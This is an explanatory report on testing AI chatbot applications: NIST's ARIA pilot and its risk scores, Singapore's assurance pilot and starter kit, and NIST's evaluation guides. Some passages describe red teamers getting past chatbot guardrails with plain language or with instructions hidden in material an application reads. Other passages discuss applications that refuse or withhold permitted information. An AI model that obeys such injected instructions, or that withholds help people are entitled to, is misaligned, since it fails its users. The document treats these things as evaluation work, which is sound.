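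### The case for benchmarks

The simplest argument for fixed datasets is that they take less time and labor than trials with people. Chang and colleagues could collect 50 answers per question from each model by rerunning it, while the biology trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Companies released new models twice during the trial, and participants were allowed to use them, so the result doesn't describe any single model. With a benchmark, testers can put the same questions to every new model within hours of its release.

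Benchmarks can also reveal faults before anyone gets hurt. If a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses on a fixed set of questions, its developers don't need a trial with patients to know they must fix it. A good score is much weaker evidence of safety, because patients will ask questions the test didn't include.

Simulated users may offer a compromise between benchmarks and tests with real people. Chang and colleagues trained a language model on real conversations to play the user, then tested it on new questions. The simulated results had a correlation of 0.63 with real users' accuracy for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. When the models answered the questions alone, in their own words, their scores had correlations of 0.49 and 0.61. The simulator therefore predicted real users' accuracy better than a well-designed benchmark for GPT-4o, but hardly better for Llama.

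Defenders of benchmarks can also reply that many failures come from misinterpreting the score. The 81 per cent gain in average precision was a correct measurement on 14 queries, but it would have been a mistake to expect people to find 81 per cent more answers. That is a fair reply, though readers need enough information to interpret a score properly. Schwartz and Waters write that a "hallucination rate" of 11 per cent, the rate at which a model makes things up, is little help to a manager who doesn't know what it is 11 per cent of, or for which users. They add that leaders typically rely on benchmarks because they have few other figures. Even so, Schwartz and Waters present their own tests with users as a complement to benchmarks.

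### When a score carries over

A benchmark score is most likely to predict results in use when the test items are new to the system and resemble the inputs it will receive. For a chatbot, this means testing it on the vague and incomplete messages people send, in their own languages. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. An Ethiopian ministry could have learned very little from an average score over mostly American questions.

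A test of a system alone predicts results in use better when the system depends less on its user. If a program sorts scanned forms without human help, its accuracy on a representative sample of those forms should be close to its accuracy in use. If users have to describe a problem and judge the answer, the results also depend on their skill, so a test with doctors may be a poor guide to how well patients will do with the same system.

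For a benchmark score to predict results in use, the part tested must also be what limits those results. Better written advice will not help much if a novice keeps contaminating the cells while handling them, and better matching software will not help much if the camera at a border gate fails to photograph the traveller.

In the search studies, a difference of about 30 per cent in average precision brought no detectable benefit, although much larger differences did. That figure is specific to search, but a lead of one or two points on a leaderboard is rarely a good reason to choose one product over another. The benefit may also be less work rather than better answers, so a buyer should decide in advance which matters.

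A test result also applies only to the system that was tested. An application's instructions, data sources and safeguards can change the model's answers. Training a model to sound warmer made it less accurate without lowering its benchmark scores, so an operator who changes a chatbot's manner can't assume that an earlier test still applies.

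## How does NIST's ARIA programme test an application with people?

In 2024 NIST set up Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to test whole chatbot applications with people. The American law firm Mintz (2024) dates the pilot's launch to 28 May of that year. Testing took place in the autumn. The pilot included five organisations and seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the pilot report that NIST published in November 2025 (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

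### Why NIST wanted people in the test

According to MeriTalk, the reason given at ARIA's launch was the need "to test how AI functions in realistic scenarios". *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that a chatbot's answer does good or harm only after somebody has read it, made sense of it and acted on it, and that a benchmark doesn't record any of those steps.

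Other sources of evidence also have gaps. Reports of AI incidents seldom explain in enough detail how the harm happened or who suffered it. Red teaming covers hostile use, so it alone shows little about ordinary mistakes or benefits. Companies that run chatbots have records of what happens to real users, but they don't usually release them for research. NIST therefore decided to collect its own evidence.

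An early version of the plan, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues' *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), went further and called tests based on "ground truth" irrelevant for measuring the accuracy of language models, because people use the models in so many ways. That is an overstatement, because ARIA's own assessors need to know the facts before they can decide whether a chatbot has made up a railway line.

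The final plan is Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues' *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). It describes ARIA as research and rules out using it for oversight or certification. ARIA also does not aim to find the most accurate model.

### Harmless tasks that stand in for risky ones

NIST did not want to use real private data in its tests, so it wrote proxy scenarios, which are harmless tasks that stand in for risky ones. The pilot had three, each with a guardrail, a rule about what the application may tell the user.

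| Scenario | Risk it stands for | Example of releasing forbidden content | Example of withholding permitted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers: discuss a series without giving away the plot | Easier access to private, proprietary or dangerous information | Revealing who dies at the end | Refusing to name other shows the actors have been in |
| Meal Planner: suggest food that suits the user's diet and preferences | Worse performance for some groups of users | Giving a recipe with nuts to someone with a nut allergy | Refusing to give a suitable recipe |
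| Pathfinder: help to plan a trip | False information, confidently stated | Suggesting a drive from San Diego to Honolulu | Refusing to describe a real route |

Proxies remove the dangerous information and keep the behaviour around it. A person trying to get a secret out of a chatbot might ask directly, rephrase the question and then pretend to be somebody else, whether the secret is a home address or the end of a television series. Proxies also let NIST give every application the same task and repeat it for years. Schwartz and colleagues compare them with NIST's speaker recognition tests, which began in 1996 and use recorded telephone conversations to study a skill that banks and call centres need.

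An application breaks a guardrail if it releases forbidden content or withholds permitted content. Without the second condition, a chatbot could pass by refusing every question. But NIST's score has a single item for both kinds of violation, so a reader can't tell whether an application leaks information or is too cautious.

It is still unclear how well the proxies represent the real risks, and NIST promises in its design document to examine this in every round of ARIA. Pathfinder is probably the most representative, because an invented railway line is itself a confident falsehood. TV Spoilers is more doubtful. Developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous information and often add filters to catch them, but they have little reason to do the same for television plots. An application could therefore fail the TV Spoilers test and still protect information that matters. Users' motives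 also differ, because someone asking about a series usually doesn't want spoilers, while someone seeking another person's address is trying to get it. Ordinary use in this scenario can therefore test only for accidental disclosure.

Another weakness of Meal Planner is that testers can detect unequal performance only by comparing many users from different groups, whereas they can see that a recipe ignores an allergy from one user's case.

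Evaluators could check TV Spoilers directly by planting invented confidential records in a set of applications and seeing whether those that leak spoilers also leak the records. The pilot's seven applications, across three scenarios, would have been too few for this.

### Scripts, attacks and ordinary use

Developers adapted their applications to the scenarios and guardrails that NIST had published. NIST then accessed the applications over the internet, whereas in its face recognition tests it runs developers' software on its own computers. All testers used the same NIST interface, which hid the name of the application. Applications could not retain anything from one session to the next, so every tester started with the same system. This makes the test fairer but leaves out memory of earlier conversations, a common feature of commercial chatbots. Schwartz and colleagues say that modelling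 users over time is important for future evaluations but beyond ARIA's scope.

Every application had to go through three levels of testing. The first, model testing, used an automated script to check that the application could do its job and that its guardrail held when a user asked directly. The pilot's scripts had three prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner (NIST, 2025). Seven of the Meal Planner prompts were about making hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a $50 budget or a nut allergy. NIST kept this level small because it assumed that developers had already tested their models thoroughly.

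The second level is red teaming, which NIST ran with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). Participants were instructed to make the applications break their guardrails in either direction. Afterwards they reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks had taken.

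Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own red team may be too uniform and may look only for harms the company has thought of. Open recruitment is a reasonable response. But volunteers differ in skill and persistence, so a low number of successful attacks may mean that the application is strong or that the attackers were weak.

For field testing, the third level, NIST planned to recruit volunteers from the federal government. Their instructions were to begin with a conversation on any topic, then learn about a television series without seeing spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip. They chose the series, diet and destination themselves, and continued until they felt they had what they needed. Their requests could therefore be far more varied than those in the hamburger script.

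After each task, the field testers filled in a questionnaire. They rated the information on seven-point scales, such as "unhelpful" to "helpful", and said whether they trusted the application. They also said whether it had revealed spoilers, ignored their dietary needs or given false travel information. The last questions asked how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip, so the answers record what they intended to do, which may differ from what they later did.

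Users also can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. A tester who has never been to Baltimore may believe that a museum the application made up is really there, and a tester who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. To account for this, the plan compares what users noticed with what trained assessors found in the same conversation, and calls the difference the "exposure-perception gap".

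NIST expects to have hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers once the programme is fully running. The pilot was much smaller. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analysed three of the combinations of application and task, using answers from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. For this analysis, annotators had assessed 196 sessions, each a conversation between one tester and one application.

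### What the annotators could not decide

Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues in the whole pilot. The design document required annotators to complete training and pass a test first. NIST gave them reference material because identifying a spoiler requires knowing the plot. It did not tell them which level of testing a dialogue came from, although an attack is often easy to recognise. They had to judge what was in the dialogue without guessing at the user's motives.

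The main question was whether the application had broken its guardrail. Four annotators produced 964 assessments of risk, or about two per dialogue. They answered yes in 185 and no in 445. In another 111, or 12 per cent, they were "unable to determine" the answer. In the remaining 223, they did not reach the question because of how they had answered an earlier one about whether the response had dealt with the user's query. Altogether, 35 per cent of the assessments contained no verdict on the guardrail.

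The annotators could also discuss hard cases and try to agree, a step that NIST calls calibration. The calibrated results contain 49 violations and 218 non-violations, with no undecided cases. Violations make up 18 per cent of these results, compared with 29 per cent of the definite answers before calibration. There are fewer calibrated results than dialogues, so the two percentages may describe different mixes of conversations.

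If annotators still disagree after discussion, the design document says to keep their separate answers rather than take a majority vote. This preserves real differences of opinion, such as whether a hint about a romance counts as a spoiler, and the score then reflects the disagreement.

Annotators also assessed qualities other than safety. According to the design document, they answer a question about usefulness for every dialogue, but answer questions about content quality, conversational flow and the chatbot's style only for dialogues with a violation. The pilot therefore produced 391 assessments of usefulness but only 65 of content and 62 of conversational flow.

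### How a measurement tree works

ARIA combines the annotators' and testers' answers into the Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. "Contextual robustness" is an application's ability to keep working properly in different circumstances and for users with different expectations.

AI systems are "extremely complex", according to Mark Przybocki, who leads NIST's information access division (GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). NIST therefore publishes the index as a measurement tree, with the individual answers at the bottom. Each higher point summarises the points below it, using a rule that the designers choose. A developer can start from the overall score and work down to the answers behind it.

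The overall score depends on the rule used to combine scores at each point in the tree. Greenberg and colleagues give an example with four pieces of data, 1, 3, 2 and 2, in two pairs. If every point takes the mean, the pairs score 2 and 2, and the overall score is 2. If every point takes the maximum, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the overall score is 3. Grouping can also change the score. If the designers put the 1 by itself and the other three numbers together, the means are 1 and 2.33, and the overall score drops from 2 to 1.67.

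NIST planned to begin with four kinds of risk and eventually cover ten. The published trees cover one, the risk that an application is not valid and reliable, meaning that it does not do what its intended use requires. Staff decided which questions counted towards this risk after testing ended. NIST says it intends to choose them beforehand in future, which would give the designers less room to influence the result.

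### The meal planner's score

Greenberg and colleagues analysed a Meal Planner application that used an open-source language model with extra training. The application's tree shows how the index works and where it is weak. Annotators answered the same five questions at every level of testing, with these results.

| What the annotators assessed | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
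| Application did not work as claimed | 9.00 | 3.15 | 1.88 |
| Response did not deal with the query | 7.00 | 3.05 | 2.92 |
| Guardrail violation | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| Out-of-date information | 4.24 | 3.35 | 5.12 |
| User dissatisfaction | 5.95 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| Mean of these five | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Model testing has no human users to question, so its score is just the mean of the five:

(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30

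For red teaming, the annotators' mean is 3.74 once three more questions are included. The red teamers' own answers average 3.05, and the mean of the two figures is 3.39. For field testing, the annotators' mean is 3.56 once two more questions are included. The median of the field testers' own scores is 2.03, and the mean of the two figures is 2.80.

The index then takes the highest of the three levels:

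overall score = max(6.30, 3.39, 2.80) = 6.30

The overall score of 6.30 therefore came entirely from a few scripted prompts. It would have been the same even if the field testers had found the application perfect. The mean of the three levels' scores would have been 4.16.

The designers had a good reason to take the maximum. They wanted to keep an application's strengths from hiding its weaknesses, and high user satisfaction should not offset the harm of giving someone a dangerous recipe. But the maximum also tends to select the result with the largest upward error. If all three levels had a true score of 3, and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three would average about 3.8. Smaller samples have larger errors, so testing an application less thoroughly will tend to make it look riskier.

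Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap between the model testing results and the field testers' opinions. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed in the scripted dialogues. The model may perform poorly on single automated prompts. Or the prompts and the method may not reflect how people really plan meals.

The first explanation can account for only a small part of the gap, because the annotators themselves found fewer problems in ordinary use. When they answered the same five questions about the field testers' conversations, the mean was 2.84, less than half the figure for the scripts.

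The red-teaming results also suggest that the scripts are at fault, since an application is unlikely to work worse when asked for hot dogs than when people are trying to break it. Some of the prompts begin as if they continue an earlier conversation, with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant". If the script sent each of these by itself, they would confuse a person too. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores come from small samples, so they could also be due to chance.

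### Lukewarm users and a risk score

Red teaming set the travel planner's overall score of 2.88, and field testing set the television application's overall score of 4.29.

Field testers gave the television application a score of 0.0, the best possible, for revealing spoilers, but 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. If the best rating on a seven-point scale counts as 0 and the worst as 10, a score of 5.00 corresponds to a rating of 4, the midpoint. The application's overall score of 4.29 was therefore high partly because users were lukewarm about it, not because they had seen spoilers. Counting unhelpfulness fits NIST's definition, since an unhelpful application does not fulfil its purpose, but it means that the overall score is not a measure of danger.

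Annotators gave the same application 3.26 for guardrail violations in field testing, so they found some problems. Their question also covered withholding harmless information, whereas the testers were asked only about spoilers, so both results can be right.

The score also depends on using the median rather than the mean. The field testers' five scores for this application were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.0, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would have lowered the field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46, and the red-teaming score of 3.55 would then have determined the overall score.

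Some questions barely distinguish between the applications. In field testing, the scores for low-value information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, and in red teaming all three applications scored 4.69. Three different models doing three different tasks are unlikely to have been equally wordy. More likely, the question was not sensitive enough, or had too few answers, to show a difference.

### Why NIST does not rank the applications

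NIST warns against comparing the three scores. Each belongs to a different model and a different task, and none has an estimate of uncertainty. Greenberg and colleagues say that without such estimates, the trees are better for describing a system than for comparing it with others.

The mathematics of the trees also limits how applications can be ranked. Greenberg and colleagues count one tree as no riskier than another only if its score is equal or lower at every point. The travel planner had lower scores than the meal planner at all three levels of testing, but in red teaming, annotators gave it 3.64 for user dissatisfaction, compared with 3.26 for the meal planner. This rule would therefore rank neither application ahead of the other, even if both had done the same task.

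Greenberg and colleagues add that many benchmarks also lack good estimates of uncertainty, although people routinely use them to rank models. That criticism is fair, but the omission matters more in ARIA because a script with eight prompts usually has a much larger sampling error than a benchmark with thousands of questions.

The remedies NIST is considering include bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing sessions and recalculating the score each time. The spread of these scores shows how much the result depends on which sessions were sampled. NIST also plans to try giving some questions more weight. Even with both changes, it would need evidence from outside the test to show whether the scripted prompts resemble real requests.

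For now, the trees are most useful to application developers. Greenberg and colleagues could tell the makers of the travel planner that its overall risk was low, but that its dialogue was unnatural and its answers included too much irrelevant material. A buyer choosing between two travel planners would learn much less from the trees.

### How close field testing comes to real use

NIST has described its test conditions in several ways. The draft plan used the phrase "quasi-real world conditions", the final plan used "pseudo-real world conditions", and the design document used "controlled real-world conditions". The pilot report's glossary calls the settings "realistic".

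ARIA's field testing is a scenario test, not an operational one, because NIST recruits the people, sets the task and provides the interface. It resembles NIST's earlier SCORE tests, in which Marines used speech translators at a mock checkpoint. Those Marines had done the job in Iraq, whereas ARIA's field testers had no particular need for the trip they were planning. Federal employees who volunteer for an AI test are also probably not typical of the public.

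The applications were also less realistic than "field testing" suggests. Developers had tuned them to NIST's scenarios, so they were not necessarily products that anybody used. A commercial chatbot, by contrast, has to handle recipes, travel and television in one conversation, along with thousands of other subjects.

Schwartz and colleagues reply that ARIA has to balance real conditions with experimental control. Control allowed NIST to record every conversation, question every user and give different applications the same task. The requests were still in people's own words, unlike benchmark questions.

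The test also had no control group like the one in the Oxford medical study, and more realism would not have fixed that. The field testers' instructions don't include planning a meal or trip without the application, so the results can't show whether people planned better with a chatbot than they would have with a cookbook or a search engine. Users can report satisfaction in questionnaires even when a chatbot brings no improvement.

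### The red-teaming report that never appeared

After the online red teaming, a second exercise took place in October 2024 at a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues write that Humane Intelligence organised it with an unnamed US government partner. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the exercise as part of NIST's ARIA programme.

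The organisers chose the red team from the 30 highest scorers in the online round. One of them, a humanities PhD who describes the event in *Red Teaming 2*, was surprised by how often plain language got round the safeguards. Four model owners supplied the targets, which included a video generator and software that answers questions about a user's documents. Two teams tried to produce failures in six categories of risk. They also had to judge whether NIST's published list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teaming.

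According to The Decoder, the participants found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, but the results never became public, reportedly for political reasons. The same participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group wrote a report on the vulnerabilities that was never published. The participant dates this to January 2025, when the US presidency changed hands, tells readers to "draw your own conclusions", and says *Wired* reported on the work that August.

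There is good evidence, including a first-hand account, that the report exists and remained unpublished. The evidence for a political motive is weaker, because it comes from press reports and a participant's hint. NIST published the main ARIA pilot report ten months later, under the new administration, so it did not suppress the whole programme.

The missing report is still a loss, because readers can't tell how serious the 139 failures were without descriptions of them. They may range from a rude joke to a serious leak of personal data. Outside developers also can't check whether their own products have the same faults. NIST's list of risks is a guide for other organisations too, and they would benefit from knowing where experienced red teamers found it hard to use.

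### Progress since the pilot

NIST had scheduled the first full evaluation for spring 2025. In June 2026, its resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed the plan, the design document, software and workshop material, but no full evaluation. Nor did it list the anonymised dialogues that, according to the design document, NIST plans to release after each series. Greenberg and colleagues provide the code for calculating the index with example data because they have to protect participants, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the annotators' judgements.

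According to a February 2026 update to Werner's (2024) article, *NIST Launches ARIA Program to Assess Societal Risks and Impacts of AI*, NIST confirmed new pilot studies in areas including medical diagnosis and financial decisions. NIST's resource page doesn't mention these studies, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The agency's list of publications includes a planning manual for organisations that want to run NIST's kind of test themselves.

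## How does an organisation design a test for its own use of AI?

In ARIA, NIST chose the tasks and developers adapted their applications to them. A hospital that has built a tool for its own doctors needs a test designed for that tool and the decisions that depend on it. Singapore began helping organisations build such tests in 2025, and NIST published two guides in 2026.

### Singapore's pilot

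In February 2025 Singapore's regulator IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran until May. It paired 17 "deployers", organisations that were using generative AI or were about to, with 16 firms that specialise in testing it. About half of the 33 participants were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. The deployers included banks, a public hospital, Changi Airport and companies that sell software to other businesses.

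According to the AI Verify Foundation, each application had to use at least one language model and be live or intended for release. An outside firm had to test both the application and the underlying model. Of the 17 applications, nine were in full use, seven were open to a limited group and one was still in testing. Twelve served the deployer's staff and five served customers or the public.

IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how organisations choose risks and build tests, and did not ask to see the test results. Keeping the results confidential probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it also means that outsiders can't tell how well any of the 17 applications performed.

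Each pair had to decide which risks to test, how to measure them, what inputs to give the application and who or what would grade the output. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on the work over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases.

### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital built an application that summarises colonoscopy reports and laboratory reports on the patient's tissue, and recommends follow-up under American clinical guidelines. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary.

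The hospital worried that a summary might get clinical facts wrong or give advice the guidelines don't support. It also doubted its existing test, an off-the-shelf score for summary quality. Such a score may give equal weight to every claim in the source, even though a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless.

The tester, the software consultancy SoftServe, split the task into two steps, extracting eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and turning those facts into a recommendation. The hospital changed its instructions to the model so that the application would list these facts in a fixed format. Its experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as rules in a computer program, which always gives the same advice for the same facts. SoftServe could then run four checks.

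| What SoftServe checked | What it compared | Fault it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The application's facts and the experts' facts | Misreading the report |
| Recommendation | The application's advice and the experts' advice | Wrong advice, whatever the cause |
| Consistency of the facts | The application's facts with one another | Contradictions, such as no growths but a size for the largest one |
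| Consistency with the guidelines | The application's advice and the programmed rules | Misapplying the guidelines |

SoftServe did not check during the pilot whether the experts' answers were consistent, although errors in an answer key can lower the score of a system that answers correctly.

In some cases the application gave the right advice after getting a fact wrong. Suppose, to simplify, that a patient needs an early repeat examination if they have many polyps or any large polyp. An application that misses a large polyp will still give the right advice to a patient who also has many polyps, but it will give the wrong advice to a patient whose only polyp is large. A test that checked only the final advice would miss the error in the first patient's summary.

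The application extracted all eight facts at once. The foundation reports that extracting them one at a time appeared to be significantly more accurate, but this evidence is weak. The foundation says the facts extracted one at a time were part of the answer key that SoftServe used to score the application, so that method was almost certain to score higher. A fair trial would score both methods against facts that experts had read from the reports.

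The test program had faults too. It lacked rules for some unusual cases, and in some instances the reasons for a recommendation were unclear.

The foundation reports only one change to the application, the new output format. It also proposes that the application quote the passage behind each fact, so a doctor can check it quickly, and give a confidence score, so doubtful cases go to a person. No before-and-after figures show whether such changes help.

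The work took the two teams about 30 hours. A test on 100 reports is too small to justify removing the human check, because an application that makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen reports could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is about 3 per cent for 100 reports and 0.3 per cent for 1,000, the number the foundation mentions for a future test of real-world accuracy.

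### A bank's emails to clients

Standard Chartered, an international bank, built a tool that drafts emails for the managers who look after its wealthier clients. It combines the client's details and preferences, an algorithm's investment recommendations and the bank's views on the markets. A manager reviews the draft before sending it. The accounting and consulting firm PwC tested the tool.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes how the bank considered nine categories of risk and chose two for testing: breaches of its internal rules and damage to its reputation. An email might promise a return, mention a restricted investment or misstate the client's position.

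PwC used invented clients. The bank supplied 20 customer profiles, each with two draft emails, and then worked with PwC to create more, including unusual cases. This took a long time because the profiles had to make financial sense.

To score the drafts, PwC made a checklist of the bank's requirements from the tool's standing instructions. A separate large language model (LLM) then checked whether each draft met each requirement, a method known as "LLM as a judge". The score was the percentage of requirements met. The grading model also checked for hallucinations and contradictions with the client's data. Human experts graded some drafts on the same measures to check the automated grader.

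PwC also had the tool write several emails from the same inputs, to see how much they varied. Software turned each email into a list of numbers that represents its content. For two such lists, *a* and *b*,

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |*a*| is the length of *a* as an arrow. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but for the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. The maximum is 1. A high score shows only that the tool is consistent, and a tool that makes the same forbidden promise in every email would score close to 1.

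The findings are confidential, and the foundation reports no specific changes to the tool. PwC spent about 520 hours on the test and the bank about 100, about twenty times the hospital's total. The fees for using language models came to a few hundred dollars. Contracts and internal risk reviews also caused considerable delay.

A checklist drawn from the bank's instructions to a tool can test whether the tool follows them, but not whether they are sound or whether a busy manager would notice a bad draft before sending it. The percentage also gives every requirement equal weight, so a draft that meets 19 of 20 scores 95 per cent whether its one failure is omitting a greeting or promising a profit.

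### Lessons from the 17 tests

At least 15 of the 17 deployers prioritised the risk of inaccurate output, but their other concerns depended on how they used AI. Checkmate, which runs a service for checking suspicious messages, feared that fraudsters would trick the service into calling a scam genuine. A company with a recruitment tool tested it for bias by sex and race. Changi Airport measured how often its chatbot refused questions that it should have answered. *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, by Resaro, another testing firm in the pilot, reports that the same model could pass or fail hallucination tests depending on the subject and the structure of its instructions.

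Thirteen of the 17 found it hard to get suitable test data. Old records may need anonymising and fresh labels, and a new application has no records of its own. Resaro's client Tookitaki sells FinMate, an assistant for staff who investigate possible money laundering, but had no real client data to offer. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025), Resaro instead used 400 sets of artificial data for FinMate to summarise. Of these, 200 were in English, 100 were in Mandarin and 100 contained deliberate faults such as misspelt names or negative ages. Resaro also sent FinMate 300 questions, including some it should refuse, such as requests for another customer's personal details.

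Resaro scored the summaries by precision and recall, counting facts instead of documents. If a case has ten facts and the summary states eight, of which six are correct, precision is 6/8, or 75 per cent, and recall is 6/10, or 60 per cent. Low precision could mislead an investigator, and low recall could cause them to miss a warning sign. One limit of artificial data is that they contain only the faults someone thought to include.

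Rare failures also need far more test cases than most pairs had. Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes in the foundation's report that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. That figure is too low. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in 10,000 prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 0.63

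or 63 per cent. Reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000 prompts.

The foundation also recommends looking "under the hood" of an application, as SoftServe did when it scored facts and advice separately. This can also help red teamers. Checkmate's application works in several steps, and the testers could aim their attacks better once they knew what passed from one step to the next. Four of the pairs reported that they could not trace enough of what happened inside the application they were testing.

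Language models graded the output in 13 of the 17 cases and people did so in 14, or the reverse (the foundation's text and table disagree). Automated graders are fast and don't get tired, but their mistakes are easy to overlook. Suppose that experts find forbidden promises in 10 of 100 emails. A grader catches six of them and wrongly flags four harmless emails. It agrees with the experts on 92 of the 100 emails, but misses 40 per cent of the emails with forbidden promises. Deployers should therefore check a grader separately on good and bad outputs.

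A grader may also favour text from a model of its own family. Leigh Bates of PwC names this as a risk but says PwC has not seen it in its own tests. Shameek Kundu of the AI Verify Foundation wants people involved at every stage because the technology is "not good enough for us to blindly trust", as quoted in EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

### The Starter Kit

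IMDA drew on the pilot when writing its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines published in January 2026 after more than 60 companies had commented. A 2025 draft covered four risks, and the final version adds a fifth, biased decisions. For each risk, IMDA recommends testing the whole application and lists parts to examine, particularly when the results are disappointing.

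| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask questions within its subject, and others outside it to see whether it invents answers | The search that finds documents for the model |
| Bias in decisions | Compare outcomes between groups; change one personal detail and see whether the decision changes | Model, standing instructions, input filters |
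| Undesirable content | See what harmful content it produces, how easily, and whether it also refuses harmless requests | Input and output filters, standing instructions |
| Data leakage | See what sensitive data it reveals, how easily, and whether it also refuses harmless requests | Input and output filters, standing instructions |
| Adversarial prompts | Attack it directly, and through instructions hidden in material that it reads | Input and output filters, standing instructions |

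The two bias tests measure different things. If a recruitment tool shortlists 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the outcomes are unequal, but differences in the applicants' qualifications may explain some or all of the gap. If the tool shortlists an application from John but rejects it when the tester changes only the name to Joan, the name has affected the decision. This second test can miss bias that works through other details, such as a career break.

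Under the kit, an organisation first identifies its risks and sets a threshold for each, then tests the application, and finally decides whether the results are good enough for release. IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries. Setting the thresholds before testing guards against an organisation choosing ones that its results already meet.

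The pilot's influence is clearest in the division between whole applications and their parts. The checks for excessive refusals also resemble Changi Airport's test. IMDA still recommends existing benchmarks where they fit the use, because they save work and allow comparison with similar applications. It lists no benchmarks for bias or data leakage, because what counts as fair or secret varies too much. Five of IMDA's own benchmarks, on facts, law and harmful content in Singapore and Southeast Asia, were still in development when the kit came out.

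### NIST's two guides

NIST's draft guide, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers a wider range of technology, from statistical models to AI agents. NIST published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 6 October. An organisation that follows the guide builds its own "TEVV-Athlon", in which it tests a system with Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

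The consultant Larry Marks lists the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate" (Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*). The Singapore hospital did not use the framework, but its application can show how the stages might work.

The hospital would first state what it needs to know, for instance whether doctors can safely use the summaries without rereading every report. It would then define what to measure and build the test. The test's Blocks might be correct facts, correct advice and the errors that doctors overlook. An Event might be a session in which doctors work through old reports using the application's summaries, some of which contain known mistakes. A Tool might be SoftServe's program for checking advice against the guidelines.

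Next, the hospital would run the test and collect the data. In the last stage, it would ask what the results mean for its decision. Suppose that 4 per cent of summaries contain a serious error and that doctors notice three-quarters of those. One summary in 100 would then mislead a doctor. The hospital would have to compare that rate with how often doctors make mistakes when they read the reports unaided. If it had no such figure, it would need to measure that next.

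This plan would add a test of what doctors do with the application's errors. SoftServe measured the errors in the pilot, but not how doctors respond to them. Marks reports that NIST recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing, and warns about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

The other guide is the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, which NIST published on 18 September 2026. It sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for a single application. Such a test takes more preparation than only scoring outputs, because the organisation has to write tasks, recruit people and train annotators. The TEVV-Athlon framework is broader, and an organisation could use it to plan a test with no human participants.

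### From a worry to a measurement

Managers often begin with a worry such as "people will trust this too much", which is too vague to measure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to make such worries precise before anyone chooses a test. Schwartz was also first author on ARIA's design document.

In context specification, evaluators turn concerns about an AI system into constructs, which are named and defined properties, behaviours or outcomes. They first collect concerns from the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by it. Interviews are important because written policies rarely mention time pressure or unofficial shortcuts. The evaluators then group the concerns, define a construct for each group and decide what they could observe as evidence of it.

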